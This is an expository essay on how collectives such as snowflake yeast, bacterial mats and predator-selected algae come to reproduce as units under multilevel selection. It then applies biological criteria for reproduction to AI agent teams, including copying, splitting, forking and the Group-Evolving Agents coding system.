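The clusters reproduce by breaking as they grow. Dividing cells press against their neighbours until the strain snaps a connection and a piece comes away. No gene for cluster reproduction had to evolve first, and the researchers did not have to cut the clusters. They saw clusters release offspring during about 12 hours of growth, so breaking does not depend on the daily settling step. The spread of clusters did depend on settling in a later experiment, reported in *Multispecies interactions shape the transition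 to multicellularity*, where baker's yeast became multicellular by day 19 with settling selection and never without it.

The cells in a snowflake are connected like a branching tree, with no loops. If all the cells divide in step, a 16-celled snowflake has one founding cell, four cells attached directly to it, six cells two steps away, four cells three steps away and one cell four steps away. Breaking any connection cuts off a whole branch, and every other cell in that branch descends from the cell at its base. Even a propagule of many cells has therefore passed through a *single-cell bottleneck*, meaning that all its members descend from one recent cell.

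The bottleneck matters because it sorts mutants into groups of their own. Suppose that half the cells in a 16-celled snowflake descend from one mutant with larger cells. If every connection is equally likely to break, Ratcliff and colleagues' formula gives a chance of about 53 per cent that the next propagule consists entirely of mutants. If the 16 cells were instead a loose clump that shed random groups of up to eight cells, the chance would be 0.6 per cent. For a 256-celled clump, it would be about one in 10³⁹. Larger cells make the whole cluster sink faster, and normal cells in a mixed clump would share that advantage, whereas in an all-mutant cluster only mutants benefit.

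Offspring clusters also closely resemble their parents. Ratcliff and colleagues estimated the heritability of cluster size at reproduction to be 0.84 on a scale from zero to one, higher than that of most similar traits in the clonally reproducing animals they examined.

The procedure works in at least one other yeast. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports that clusters had formed in all ten populations of a dairy yeast by the tenth round of settling, although its lineage split from that of baker's yeast about 100 million years ago.

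In *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* (2021), Bozdag, Libby and colleagues evolved 20 populations of snowflake yeast for 145 daily transfers, or about 800 generations, with different supplies of oxygen. Average cluster size nearly doubled in yeast that could not use oxygen and in yeast with plenty of it, but hardly changed in yeast that depended on a moderate supply. Oxygen reaches only the outer cells of a cluster, so when it is valuable but scarce, larger clusters grow more slowly.

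Across these populations, cell shape accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in cluster size. Long cells pack together with less strain than round ones, so a cluster can grow larger before it breaks. Selection for size had therefore changed a trait of single cells, which in turn changed when the clusters reproduced. *Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits* describes the longest run, in which five populations were selected for settling on 600 consecutive days and clusters became up to 20,000 times larger. Both experiments began with yeast from which the researchers had already deleted *ACE2*, so they are evidence of how cluster reproduction changes once it exists. Only the earlier work bears on how it began.

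### Staying together or coming together

The arithmetic of bottlenecks predicts that selection among groups should work much better when cells stay with their relatives than when they clump with whatever cells are nearby. Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues tested this in *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* (2023). They engineered two kinds of yeast from the same ancestor. One was a snowflake yeast, which lacked *ACE2*. The other carried an adhesion gene that switches on in the sugar galactose and makes free cells stick together in clumps called flocs. They evolved 20 populations of each for 24 weeks, alternating a day of growth with a round of settling.

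Flocs evolved to settle 12 times as fast as their ancestor, and snowflakes only 1.3 times as fast, so flocs seemed at first to have done far better. The researchers then made each evolved yeast compete with its own ancestor and measured its advantage separately in the two halves of the daily cycle.

| Average advantage over the ancestor | Snowflake yeast | Floc yeast |
|---|---|---|
| While growing | 5.5% | 24% |
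| While settling | 28% | 3% (not statistically significant) |

The flocs' speed gave them almost no advantage when their ancestors were in the same tube, apparently because the evolved cells stuck to ancestral cells and carried them to the bottom as well. Pentz and colleagues scored how strongly each type grouped with its own kind, on a scale where 1 means complete separation and zero means random mixing. Snowflakes score 1, while five evolved flocs averaged 0.06. That near-random score also supports Ratcliff and colleagues' assumption that a loose clump sheds random groups of cells.

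Snowflakes reproduce by breaking, and each new cluster has one parent. Flocs do not reproduce in this sense, because they form, merge and change members as they sink. A floc therefore has no definite parent, and neither do most of the AI teams made from shuffled copies. Selection could favour cells that stick well or divide fast, but there were no lineages of flocs for it to act on.

The bottleneck also has a drawback. A useful new mutation in a floc population can spread through many clumps, but in snowflakes it stays within a few clusters, so chance during settling can remove it. Pentz and colleagues found much stronger effects of chance in the snowflakes for this reason.

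### Reproduction without the original regime

Selecting for fast sinking is an artificial way to favour groups. In *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, Herron, Borin and colleagues (2019) instead grew the single-celled green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* with a predator, the microbe *Paramecium*, which filters small prey from the water and cannot swallow large clusters. Each week they mixed each culture and moved a small sample to fresh medium. After 50 weeks, or about 750 generations, multicellular algae had appeared in two of the five populations with predators and in none of the three without.

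Those numbers alone are weak evidence that predators were the cause. If two of the eight populations were going to become multicellular with or without predators, both would be among the five with predators 36 per cent of the time (10 chances in 28). Better evidence comes from a separate test in which the researchers exposed evolved strains to rotifers, another filter-feeding predator. Single-celled strains suffered about 2.5 times as much predation as multicellular ones.

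The evolved algae reproduce in several ways. Some strains live in clusters but release single swimming cells, much as their ancestor does. One of these also traps passing cells, so its clusters contain outside cells as well as descendants. Three strains from one population grow as clusters of direct descendants inside the mother's cell wall and release propagules that are often multicellular, with up to 64 cells. In these three, the algae's own life cycle produces new clusters from old ones, since the weekly transfers moved the algae but did not divide the clusters.

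Ordinary *Chlamydomonas* already had part of that life cycle. A cell divides several times inside its wall before the daughters swim away, and the species can form temporary clusters under stress. Herron and colleagues suggest that evolution may only have made a temporary response permanent. Even so, the change was not inevitable. In an earlier experiment that selected the same alga for settling, multicellular forms evolved in one population out of ten, whereas they had evolved in all ten populations of baker's yeast.

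The multicellular strains kept their form for four years in the laboratory without predators, so their clustering is inherited and needs no predator to trigger it. But the strains were kept separate, so this result doesn't show whether clusters could compete with single cells in a pond without predators.

In *Bacteria evolve macroscopic multicellularity by the genetic assimilation of phenotypically plastic cell clustering*, Chavhan, Dey and Lind (2023) tested more directly whether clusters could reproduce without the experimenter. The gut bacterium *E. coli* forms visible clusters in very salty broth, but these fall apart into single cells in normal broth. Every day for 50 days, the researchers washed a small piece of cluster and moved it to a new tube, gradually lowering the salt over the course of the experiment. By the end, eight of ten lines formed clusters in normal broth. Until then,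 the researchers had started every new cluster themselves. They then placed an evolved strain where it could reach fresh nutrients on its own, and old clusters gave rise to new ones without being transferred. A second strain did the same in a different set-up.

That is good evidence that the transfers had become unnecessary, at least for two strains, but weaker evidence that clusters form lineages. The ancestor's clusters grow partly by cell division and partly by picking up loose cells. If the evolved clusters do the same, a new cluster may have several parents.

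*Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) examines in theory whether a trait should outlast its scaffold. It models cells that either divide or leave for another patch. If each cell leaves with a fixed, inherited probability, there is one best probability for any amount of food, so the probability evolves back when the original conditions return. If cells instead respond to how crowded the patch is, there can be two stable states under the original conditions, one with collective organisation and one without. A period of scaffolding can then move the population from one to the other, where it stays afterwards. However, removing the scaffold in this model means restoring the original conditions in the patches. The patches remain, so the model does not answer the harder question of whether collectives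 could do without them.

### What the designs built in

In each of these experiments, collectives began to reproduce because of something other than selection among them. That cause differed between experiments, as did what the researchers arranged in advance.

| Experiment | What made new collectives | What the researchers arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial mats (Hammerschmidt and colleagues; Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues) | Transfers by hand, with an evolved switch between mat and seed | Separate vials, one founder per mat, replacement of dead lines |
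| First snowflake yeast (Ratcliff and colleagues) | Breakage under the strain of growth | Daily survival of the fastest sinkers |
| Snowflakes and flocs (Pentz and colleagues) | Breakage in snowflakes; flocs had no lineages | Both ways of forming groups, and daily settling |
| Algae with predators (Herron and colleagues) | The algae's own cycle of division and release | Predators that cannot eat large clusters |
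| *E. coli* clusters (Chavhan and colleagues) | Transfers by hand, later the clusters themselves | Salt that induced clustering, and daily choice of clusters |

Groups can therefore start to reproduce without earlier selection among groups. This can happen because someone moves their cells, because they grow until they break, or because their cells already divide and disperse in a way that forms new groups. Selection can then modify how the groups reproduce, as it did when the mats acquired their switch and the snowflake yeast began to break at a larger size.

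The experiments are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in nature, because in all of them the researchers chose conditions that favored being in a group, or in a lasting group. Black and colleagues think that natural settings with suitable patches and dispersal are probably rare, which might explain why multicellular life has not evolved more often.

The mats are the clearest case of selection on lineages of collectives, and the experiment's design also limited what fitness could mean. All surviving lines had the same chance of being copied, and the number of copies depended on how many other lines had died. An inherited trait could help a line survive, but it could not make the line leave more copies than another survivor. Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues therefore measured fitness as the probability of avoiding extinction.

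The researchers also told mat cells from seed cells by the look of their colonies on a plate, so a line counted as alive only if its two forms bred true there. This favoured switching between the forms by mutation. Animals and plants make their different cell types mostly by turning genes on and off, and Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues think their protocol left almost no chance for that kind of control to evolve. They report that it can evolve under a revised protocol, which identifies the seeds by their ability to disperse.

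## Does selection shift from the first kind to the second as new individuals evolve?

Many biologists think selection shifts from the first kind to the second during an evolutionary transition. In their view, the first kind acts early, when groups are only the setting in which members do well or badly, and the second acts later, once the groups reproduce as individuals. On this view, yeast flocs, which have no offspring flocs, are at an earlier stage than bacterial mats, which have offspring mats with a researcher's help. Okasha's 2006 book divides the transition into three stages.

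### Okasha's three stages

Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, summarise the stages by how an observer would define a collective's fitness. In stage one, collective fitness is the average fitness of the members. In stage two, the observer defines it separately, but it is still proportional to the members' average. In stage three, it is neither equal nor proportional to that average.

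Early RNA molecules could illustrate stage one. Some strands might have coded for a replicase, an enzyme that copies RNA, or acted as one themselves. Koonin (2026), in *The first major transition*, reports that researchers have evolved a strand only 45 units long that can copy RNA. A replicase copies whatever strands are nearby, including ones that contribute no replicase. Suppose the strands live in separate puddles. Within each puddle, the strands that contribute nothing multiply faster because they benefit from replicase without the burden of providing it. But puddles with more replicase produce more copies of every strand, so replicase can still spread, like altruism in Wilson's model. When rain joins the puddles, the strands mix. No puddle has offspring puddles, so a puddle's fitness can only be the average number of copies per strand.

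### Michod's model of multicellularity

The later stages are easier to see in a model that Michod developed with Denis Roze in the 1990s. In it, a group of cells grows from one founding cell and then releases propagules that found new groups. A cell's fitness is the rate at which it divides, and an organism's fitness is the rate at which it produces propagules.

Each cell either cooperates or defects. Groups with more cooperators produce more propagules, but defectors divide 1.1 times as fast as cooperators. At each division, a cooperator has a 0.3 per cent chance of mutating into a defector, and defectors never mutate back. A group grows long enough for its cooperators to divide 40 times. These numbers imply that about 40 per cent of its cells are defectors by then, even if the founder was a cooperator.

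A second gene can set aside a *germ line*, a separate line of cells that produces the propagules. The germ line stops dividing after five rounds instead of 40, so under 2 per cent of its cells are defectors. In Michod's simulation, this gene spreads through the whole population within 60 generations because it becomes associated with cooperation, and cooperators are fitter overall. The share of cooperators rises from almost zero to more than 90 per cent. The heritability of group fitness, meaning how closely the fitness of offspring groups matches that of their parent groups, rises from about 0.6 to almost 1.

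According to Shelton and Michod, the average division rate of cells falls during this change while the average fitness of groups rises. Biologists call this pattern *fitness decoupling*, and some describe it as a transfer of fitness from cells to organisms.

Michod treats groups as under first-kind selection before the germ line evolves and second-kind selection afterwards. But the groups release propagules from the beginning, so an observer could count offspring groups all along. The model therefore explains little about how groups leave stage one. The biologists Rainey and De Monte raised a related objection in 2014, that multilevel selection theory describes cells before and after the transition but does not explain how selection moves from cells to groups. Michod replies that the model follows the change over time and shows heritability increasing. It does, but heritability already starts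 at 0.6, partly because every group grows from a single cell. The simulation explains how inheritance between groups becomes stronger, but not where it came from. Michod and Roze did study groups founded by several cells in other versions of the model, to see how the single-cell start might evolve.

### When group success is a side effect

In stage two, a critic can doubt that selection acts on collectives at all. The palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba argued in the 1980s that biologists should separate selection from *sorting*, which is any difference in survival or reproduction, whatever its cause. Selection among species requires the cause to lie in the species themselves. For example, one branch of antelopes might split into more species than another only because its animals are picky eaters and become isolated where their food grows. That would be sorting among species but not selection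 among them, because the difference is a side effect of what individual animals eat.

The same worry applies whenever a collective's fitness is proportional to the average fitness of its members. Suppose the cells in one clump divide 10 per cent faster than those in another, and the clump therefore leaves 10 per cent more offspring clumps. The difference in the clumps' fitness could be a side effect of the difference in their cells' fitness.

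Proportional fitness does not prove that it is a side effect, however. If large colonies protect their cells from predators, cells and colonies will do well together, and the cause will be a feature of the colony. Shelton and Michod's counterfactual fitness, the fitness a cell would have alone, can separate the two cases. They split the change in a trait's average into two parts:

change = Cov(Ω, *z*) / *w̄* + Cov(Δ*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

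*z* is the trait, Ω is the fitness a cell would have alone, Δ*w* is how much living in the group changes that fitness, and *w̄* is the average fitness. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. The first term is the change that would have happened if every cell had lived alone, and the second is the change due to the group.

For example, suppose one type of cell leaves 0.2 more offspring than another when both live alone, and 0.9 more when each lives in colonies of its own type. Two-ninths of the change would have happened without colonies, and the colonies account for the other seven-ninths. This makes Vrba's worry a matter of degree. In the usual way of dividing up the change with the Price equation, all of it would count as group selection, however small the colony's effect, because the cells within each colony do not differ.

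### Groups that reproduce from the start

Some groups seem to skip the first stage, in which groups have no offspring groups. Scaffolded patches have parent patches from the first round of dispersal, before the cells have evolved any trait for group life. Snowflake clusters have offspring as soon as they break. Okasha (2022), in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, writes that the first many-celled organisms were probably clusters of cells that had failed to separate fully from their parents. If those clusters broke up the way snowflake clusters do, many-celled life may have skipped the first stage too.

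A defender of the three stages can reply that the patches merely start at stage two, because the two counts of fitness agree and the cells' growth rate explains which patches succeed. If so, the patches still have to go through the later part of the sequence.

Koonin's account of the origin of life is harder to fit into a shift from the first kind to the second. Small bubbles of fat can grow, become unstable and divide without any genes. Koonin proposes that dividing protocells of roughly this kind, with a simple chemistry inside, existed before any replicating molecules. These protocells would have had offspring before they contained any replicating members whose fitness could be averaged.

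Koonin also describes simulations in which replicating molecules appear inside some protocells. Some of these molecules help their protocell reproduce, and others are parasites that only use its resources. If the molecules copy themselves as fast as they can, the parasites multiply, the protocells carrying them run out of the resources they need to divide, and empty protocells outcompete them. If the molecules copy themselves once per division, the protocells that carry them outcompete the empty ones. A dividing protocell splits its molecules randomly between its offspring, so some offspring receive only helpful ones, and their descendants take over.

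How life began is still unsettled, and the simulations show only that Koonin's order of events could work. But they give a clear example of collectives whose reproduction does not develop from their members' reproduction.

Okasha also warns that cooperation among a group's members need not lead to a transition, and that intermediate levels may be stable. Multicellular life has evolved at least 16 times, but the vast majority of bacterial lineages have stayed close to their ancient form. Okasha thinks this record cannot settle whether life has an inherent tendency to form larger individuals, because anyone who believes in the tendency can attribute the exceptions to obstacles.

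### Trade-offs instead of decoupling

The other main objection concerns stage three. If fitness at both levels is measured over the same events, and collectives settle into a stable range of sizes, the two values must be equal. In Michod's model, a cell's fitness is its division rate while the body grows, which leaves out what happens when the body reproduces. That rate does fall, but the cells lose no long-run fitness to the organism. Bourrat and colleagues therefore call decoupling a metaphor and propose tracking the cells' traits instead.

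In the model, each cell divides its effort between growth and survival. Effort spent on survival makes a difference only in groups. A lone cell has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each time step whatever it does, so its best strategy is to put everything into growth. A group of such cells would die immediately, so when groups form, selection favours spending some effort on survival. This raises the fitness of the whole life cycle but lowers the fitness the cells would have alone.

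An observer who compared those two values would report decoupling, but the cells' lower fitness when living alone would not be causing anything. Bourrat and colleagues give the example of the long cells that evolved in snowflake yeast. If long cells had also been better for single yeast, the clusters would have evolved in the same way, but nobody would have seen any decoupling.

A second version of the model allows mutations to change growth and survival separately. The two effects usually go in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.9, so only about 7 per cent of mutations improve both traits, compared with 25 per cent if the effects were unrelated. At first the population moves quickly along the old trade-off, gaining survival and losing growth. Near the best compromise, the common mutations, which improve one trait at the expense of the other, stop helping. The rare mutations that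 improve both traits then move the population slowly away from the trade-off. Bourrat and colleagues call this *trade-off breaking* and propose it as a marker of a transition. During this slow phase, the fitness the cells would have alone no longer has to fall and may even rise.

They find the same pattern in the patch model when mutations that affect sterile cells are rarer than mutations that affect growth. The growth rate first falls, then rises again as sterile cells that help with dispersal become more common.

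Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, are a natural example. Photosynthesis produces oxygen, which disables the enzyme that many of them use to take nitrogen from the air. Some single-celled species photosynthesise by day and collect nitrogen by night. *Anabaena*, which grows in long filaments, does both at once because some of its cells only collect nitrogen, which they exchange for carbon compounds from their neighbours.

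Bourrat and colleagues, including three of the original experimenters (Hammerschmidt, Rose and Rainey), also reinterpret the *Pseudomonas* experiment, in which the evolved lines were better at leaving new mats but had fewer cells per mat. In the new analysis, most evolved lines had moved along a trade-off, persisting better but having fewer cells. Two lines persisted better without losing cells. Bourrat and colleagues attribute this to the genetic switch between mat and seed, and tentatively suggest that a higher mutation rate had helped these lines find rare mutations sooner.

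Two lines that stand out on a graph are weak evidence for a general pattern, and Bourrat and colleagues say that biologists still need better statistical methods to identify such cases. Trade-offs also break outside transitions, for instance when animals evolve new body plans, so a broken trade-off is a useful marker only where groups have already formed. Still, the two lines count against the idea that collectives can improve only at their members' expense.

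Shelton and Michod had already answered an earlier form of this criticism. They say that decoupling always referred to the fitness cells would have alone, and concede that Michod's 2005 wording may have confused critics by omitting the word "would". They also defend the word "transfer", because altruism harms the cells that perform it and benefits their group. Bourrat and colleagues reply that the fitness cells would have in another situation cannot move from one level to another, though they accept it as a useful way to detect trade-offs.

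The remaining dispute is mostly about a word, except for one prediction. Shelton and Michod measure progress through a transition by how far the fitness that cells would have if they lived alone has fallen. If trade-offs often break, that fitness could rise again late in a transition, and by their measure the transition would be going backwards while the group was becoming more integrated. Experimenters could test this by separating cells from evolving groups at intervals and growing them alone, although Bourrat and colleagues note that biologists have not agreed on how to measure this fitness.

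### Telling which stage a collective has reached

The stages do not always occur in this order, because some groups reproduce from the start and others never do. The order is plausible for groups that form when members gather from different places, such as RNA strands in puddles, because no one can count a group's offspring until new groups have identifiable parent groups. It is uncertain how many real transitions followed this order. Okasha also doubts that one theory could cover every transition and still be detailed enough to explain any of them well.

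The step from stage two to stage three is partly a convenience of description, because it depends on which measure of the members' fitness the observer chooses. But some of the changes biologists associate with this step are real, and biologists can look for them directly.

| Observation | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| New groups have no identifiable parent groups | Stage one |
| Groups have parents, but their members would differ just as much in success if they lived alone | Stage two, with group success a side effect |
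| Groups have parents, and the differences in success largely disappear when members live alone | Selection on a feature of the group, in stage two or three |
| Groups leave more offspring groups while their members divide more slowly | Stage three, if division rate is the measure of member fitness |
| Groups improve in two ways that a trade-off once kept apart | A late phase of the transition, whichever measure the observer uses |

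Difficulty in returning to solitary life is a less useful sign. In *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016) model mutations that help cells in groups but harm cells living alone, making it harder to return to single-celled life. Their model does not assign cells to particular groups or track how the groups reproduce, and they conclude that such mutations could stabilise groups under either kind of selection.

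By these tests, yeast flocs are in stage one and the simplest scaffolded patches are in stage two. The two exceptional lines of *Pseudomonas* show signs of the late phase, although researchers still had to carry their cells from one vial to the next. A collective can therefore be far along in a transition and still need help to reproduce.

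## What would count as reproduction of an AI agent team?

AI agent teams need help to reproduce, because a person or a program has to start the new agents. The bacterial mats in the laboratory also needed help, but the researchers still knew which mat had come from which. It is harder to tell whether a new AI team has been produced, because an operator can copy a team, enlarge it, swap its agents one at a time or rewrite its rules, and some of these actions only change an existing team.

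### Criteria from biology

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, starts from an everyday idea of reproduction, in which one or more particular individuals are mainly responsible for bringing into existence a new individual of broadly the same kind. This excludes growth, which produces no new individual, and things that arise without definite parents. It also excludes waste and artefacts, such as a bird's nest. The definition is not restricted to living things.

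An AI team reproduces when a new team is distinct from the old one, an observer can name the team or teams it came from, and the older team helped determine what the new one is like. A program that a team writes for a customer is an artefact, not an offspring team. Two teams built separately from the same published advice may be nearly identical, but neither is the other's parent.

Godfrey-Smith asks whether a buffalo herd that grows and then splits has reproduced, or whether only the buffalo have. Anyone who says only the buffalo have must explain why a human birth is more than cells reproducing and taking on a certain arrangement. An AI team's arrangement consists of its roles, rules and shared memory, so whether the team has reproduced, and not just its agents, depends on how much of that arrangement passes to the new team.

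Reproduction of collectives comes in degrees. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues 2011), a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book of the same name, discusses three scales that he uses. The *bottleneck* is how far a collective narrows to a small beginning between generations. *Reproductive specialisation* is how far only certain parts can produce the next generation, as eggs and sperm do in animals. *Integration*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* explains, covers the division of labour, how much the parts depend on one another, and the boundary between the collective and its surroundings. Humans score high on all three scales, unlike buffalo herds.

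An AI team can be high on one scale and low on another. If every new team starts from one short configuration file, the bottleneck is narrow. If only that file passes to new teams, reproduction is also specialised, and whatever the running agents learn is lost when they shut down unless someone writes it into the file. Integration is high when a planner, a coder and a checker cannot finish a job without one another, and low when 20 identical agents each answer their own share of customer emails.

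### Growth, replacement and redesign

Biologists disagree about whether an exact copy counts as a new individual. Some botanists treat genetically identical plants as parts of one individual. A grove of quaking aspens can contain thousands of trunks that grew from a single root system, and the ecologist Janzen argued in 1977 that genetically identical dandelions are parts of one scattered plant. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction in the evolutionary sense cannot require genetic novelty, because bacteria divide into near-identical cells and clearly evolve. If the plants that grow from a strawberry's runners vary, produce different numbers of runners and pass on their differences, natural selection can act on them whether or not they are called new individuals.

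The strawberry case suggests a test for a team that runs in many instances. If ten instances read their instructions and notes from one shared file, an edit to the file changes all ten, and no instance can pass on a difference of its own, so adding instances is close to growth. If each instance has its own file, the operator can alter, copy or delete each file separately, and it makes sense to count ten teams.

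A team can also grow without reproducing. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, points out that one human society may grow and replace another, like grey squirrels displacing red squirrels in Britain, but that societies do not leave offspring societies as beehives leave offspring hives. Likewise, a company that moves all its work from one AI team to another makes the second team busier, and perhaps larger, without creating a new team.

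If an operator swaps a team's agents for newer ones one by one and keeps the roles, rules and memory, the team persists much as an animal's body persists while its cells turn over. Swapping all the agents at once is less clear, but there is still one team before and one after. Godfrey-Smith thinks that one thing taking another's place should not be enough to count as reproduction. An operator who saves a team, deletes it and restarts it on another server has only moved it.

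Redesigning a team resembles the way prions spread. Prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, make other proteins of the same type take on their fold. Godfrey-Smith doubts that this is reproduction, because the prion reshapes a protein that already exists. Similarly, an operator who copies Team A's rules into Team B changes an existing team. An observer could track the spread of Team A's rules, but the number of teams stays the same.

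### Copied software and material overlap

The philosopher James Griesemer sets a stricter standard. Offspring must be able to develop, and they must be made partly of matter from their parents, a condition called *material overlap*. A dividing cell meets this condition because each daughter contains part of the old cell. So does a snowflake yeast cluster that breaks in two. Griesemer (2013) defends this view, in which heredity and development are inseparable, against Godfrey-Smith's objections.

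Copied software appears to fail a test that requires matter to pass from parent to offspring. When an operator copies a team's files to a second server, no matter moves between the machines, and the second machine only sets its own circuits to the same pattern. *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?* (Babcock 2019) describes an argument for treating such cases as mere production. A photocopier makes copies of a document, but we don't normally say that the document has reproduced.

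Godfrey-Smith's main counterexample is retroviruses, such as HIV. The infected cell makes both the genetic material and the protein coat of each new virus particle, so the parent particle determines the form of its offspring but normally supplies none of the matter. Godfrey-Smith calls this *formal reproduction*. HIV clearly evolves even though it reproduces this way.

Dennett tested the idea on a case in which a couple have their genomes sequenced, a computer mixes the two sequences as sex would, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and puts it into an egg. Godfrey-Smith agreed that the child would be the couple's offspring, but he and Dennett disagreed about whether this makes inheritance a transfer of information. Shortly afterwards, the biologist Craig Venter announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome, and Godfrey-Smith wrote to Dennett that the bacterium had "a formal parent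 and a material parent". A copied AI team has the old team as its formal parent, but its nearest equivalent to a material parent is the server rather than another team.

Griesemer's reply about viruses might also allow software to count as reproducing. He argues that a virus takes ownership of the cell's material as it assembles new particles, just as food becomes part of the animal that digests it. Babcock extends this to synthetic yeast chromosomes, whose chemical building blocks laboratories often buy from manufacturers. On Babcock's account, the researchers and their machines own the material they assemble, while the yeast's lineage continues through the information they copy, so the assembler need not belong to the lineage.

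If ownership is this broad, a copied team can meet the material overlap condition, most easily when its own agents run the commands that start the copy. But a photocopier also takes in blank paper and assembles a new page, so the condition would no longer exclude photocopying, as it was meant to. Griesemer would then have to rely on development to exclude it. On a strict reading of ownership, copied teams fail the overlap condition.

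Splitting a running team could satisfy even the strict reading of Griesemer's condition, because the agents in each half may keep running in the same computer memory. But a half-team may have lost its planner, while a full copy on a distant server keeps the whole organisation without sharing any matter with the original. Selection among teams would need a team's organisation to survive, and shared matter is a poor guide to whether it has. The condition is still useful as a reminder to look for the physical machinery that does the copying, which for AI teams belongs mostly to operators and computing companies.

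An experiment Rainey reports is good evidence that outside machinery is enough. Researchers filled 60 wells with mixtures of two bacterial strains, one glowing green and the other red. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the communities and moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, so each chosen community left two offspring. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an even mixture, which looked yellow, both strains survived. The communities did nothing to reproduce themselves, but selection among them still overcame selection among the cells.

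### Founders from one team or from many

In that experiment, all the cells that founded a community came from one older community. In 1977 the biologist Montgomery Slatkin named this way of founding groups the *propagule pool*. He named the opposite extreme the *migrant pool*, in which the founders come from a mixture of many groups, as in Wilson's model of altruism.

The difference matters more as the number of founders grows. If *G* groups contribute equally to a large migrant pool and a new group has *k* founders, the chance that all of them come from one parent group is (1/*G*)^(*k*−1). That chance is one in 1,000 with ten groups and four founders, and it is always 1 with a single founder, as in Black and colleagues' patch model.

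Mixing also makes new groups more alike. Suppose half the teams in a company contain only cautious agents and the other half only hasty ones. If the operator draws new teams of four from a mixture of both, only one new team in eight will be all cautious or all hasty. If each new team takes its agents from a single parent team, every new team will be all cautious or all hasty.

The founders of an AI team bring rules as well as agents. An operator could take all the agents from one team and write new rules for them, or take one team's rules and recruit agents from anywhere. Lichens, which are partnerships of fungi and algae, have a similar complication. Some release packets containing both partners, while others release only fungal spores, which form a new lichen if they happen to meet suitable algae. The fungus in a lichen formed from spores has a definite parent lichen, but the algae may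 have come from elsewhere. Similarly, an AI team that keeps its parent's rules but draws its agents from a shared pool has one parent for its organisation and perhaps none for its membership.

### Copying, splitting, spawning, forking and rebuilding

The usual verdict on five common events follows from these criteria, although details can change it.

| Event | Usual verdict | What could change it |
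|---|---|---|
| An operator copies a team's whole configuration | Reproduction | The copies share one set of files, or the original stops |
| An operator splits a team | Reproduction of a weak kind | The halves recover the parent's roles and rules |
| An agent starts sub-agents | Growth | The sub-agents form a separate team modelled on the first |
| A user forks a template | Reproduction if the template came from a team | The template has no parent team |
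| A designer rebuilds a team | Redesign | The old team keeps running beside the new one |

When a team splits, as when a bacterium divides, neither half has to be the original. But if the planner and coder go to one half and the checkers to the other, neither half can do the parent's work. Both halves continue the parent's organisation if someone restores the missing roles from its configuration. If someone invents new roles instead, the halves inherit the parent's agents but not its organisation.

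An AI agent team would reproduce if one of its agents set up a separate team with the same roles and rules, and that team could continue after the parent team had stopped. Starting sub-agents usually just enlarges the existing team for a while, because they do one part of a job, report back and stop. Sub-agents may not even be offspring of the agent that starts them, because it often gives them quite different instructions.

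A template is a saved team design that users can copy, or fork, and then edit. If someone saved it from a running team, reproduction passes from team to file and back to team. Ferns also alternate between two forms, since their spores grow into small plants that look nothing like ferns, and the next generation has fronds again. If a company wrote the template from scratch and 1,000 users fork it, the result is 1,000 sibling teams with no parent team. Their performance affects the number of new teams only if people copy the successful ones or the company revises the template to match them. If a user combines two teams' templates, the new team has two parents, which still counts as reproduction, as it does in animals.

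Rebuilding is the hardest to classify because designers borrow to different degrees. Babcock raises the same difficulty for synthetic genomes, asking whether a genome would still be a copy if scientists had taken 1 per cent of it from yeast and guessed the other 99. There is no agreed threshold. A team that keeps one rule from an old team is at best a marginal case of offspring. A record of the designer's edits could show where the rule came from, whereas comparing the two teams would only measure their resemblance.

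### Group-Evolving Agents

Two systems from 2026 have names that suggest teams that reproduce. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) call a group of agents the fundamental unit of evolution. Each agent writes software and consists of a language model and the code that sets its tools and working methods. The agents evolve by changing that code.

An archive holds the agents, and the system gives each one a score:

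score = performance × √novelty

Performance is the share of coding tasks that the agent solves. Novelty is the average difference between the set of tasks it solves and the sets solved by its four nearest neighbours in the archive. For example, an agent that solves 60 per cent of tasks with a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.12. One that solves 50 per cent with a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.15 and ranks higher.

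The two agents with the highest scores become a parent group. The system collects records from both, including their past code changes and the log of a failed task, and gives all of these to each parent. Each parent then produces one new agent, a modified version of itself. A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can do basic coding.

The claim that a group reproduces has some basis within a single round, because the parent pair's shared records shape both agents in the new pair. But the archive stores the new agents separately, and the system ranks them separately in the next round, so the next two parents may come from different pairs. A group's lineage therefore continues beyond one round only when both members of a pair happen to be selected as parents together. New groups form much as they would from a migrant pool, although the system picks the best-scoring founders instead of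 drawing them at random.

The groups also have no performance of their own, because each agent attempts the tasks alone. The agents exchange records between attempts but do not divide the work, so the groups are not teams with roles in a shared task. Weng and colleagues present the lack of fixed descent as an advantage, since AI agents can combine skills "without the constraints of reproduction or lineage". Combining skills like this may be a good method for improving agents, but it removes the lines of descent that selection among groups would need.

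The method produced better agents than a comparison system that modifies one agent at a time and shares nothing between branches. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software projects, the method's best agent solved 71.0 per cent of the tasks and the comparison system's best agent solved 56.7 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the scores were 88.3 and 68.3 per cent. Weng and colleagues gave the two methods matching schedules of language models and let them produce about the same number of agents. They also compared the results with the best human-designed systems, which scored 71.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 52.0 per cent on Polyglot but used a different language model.

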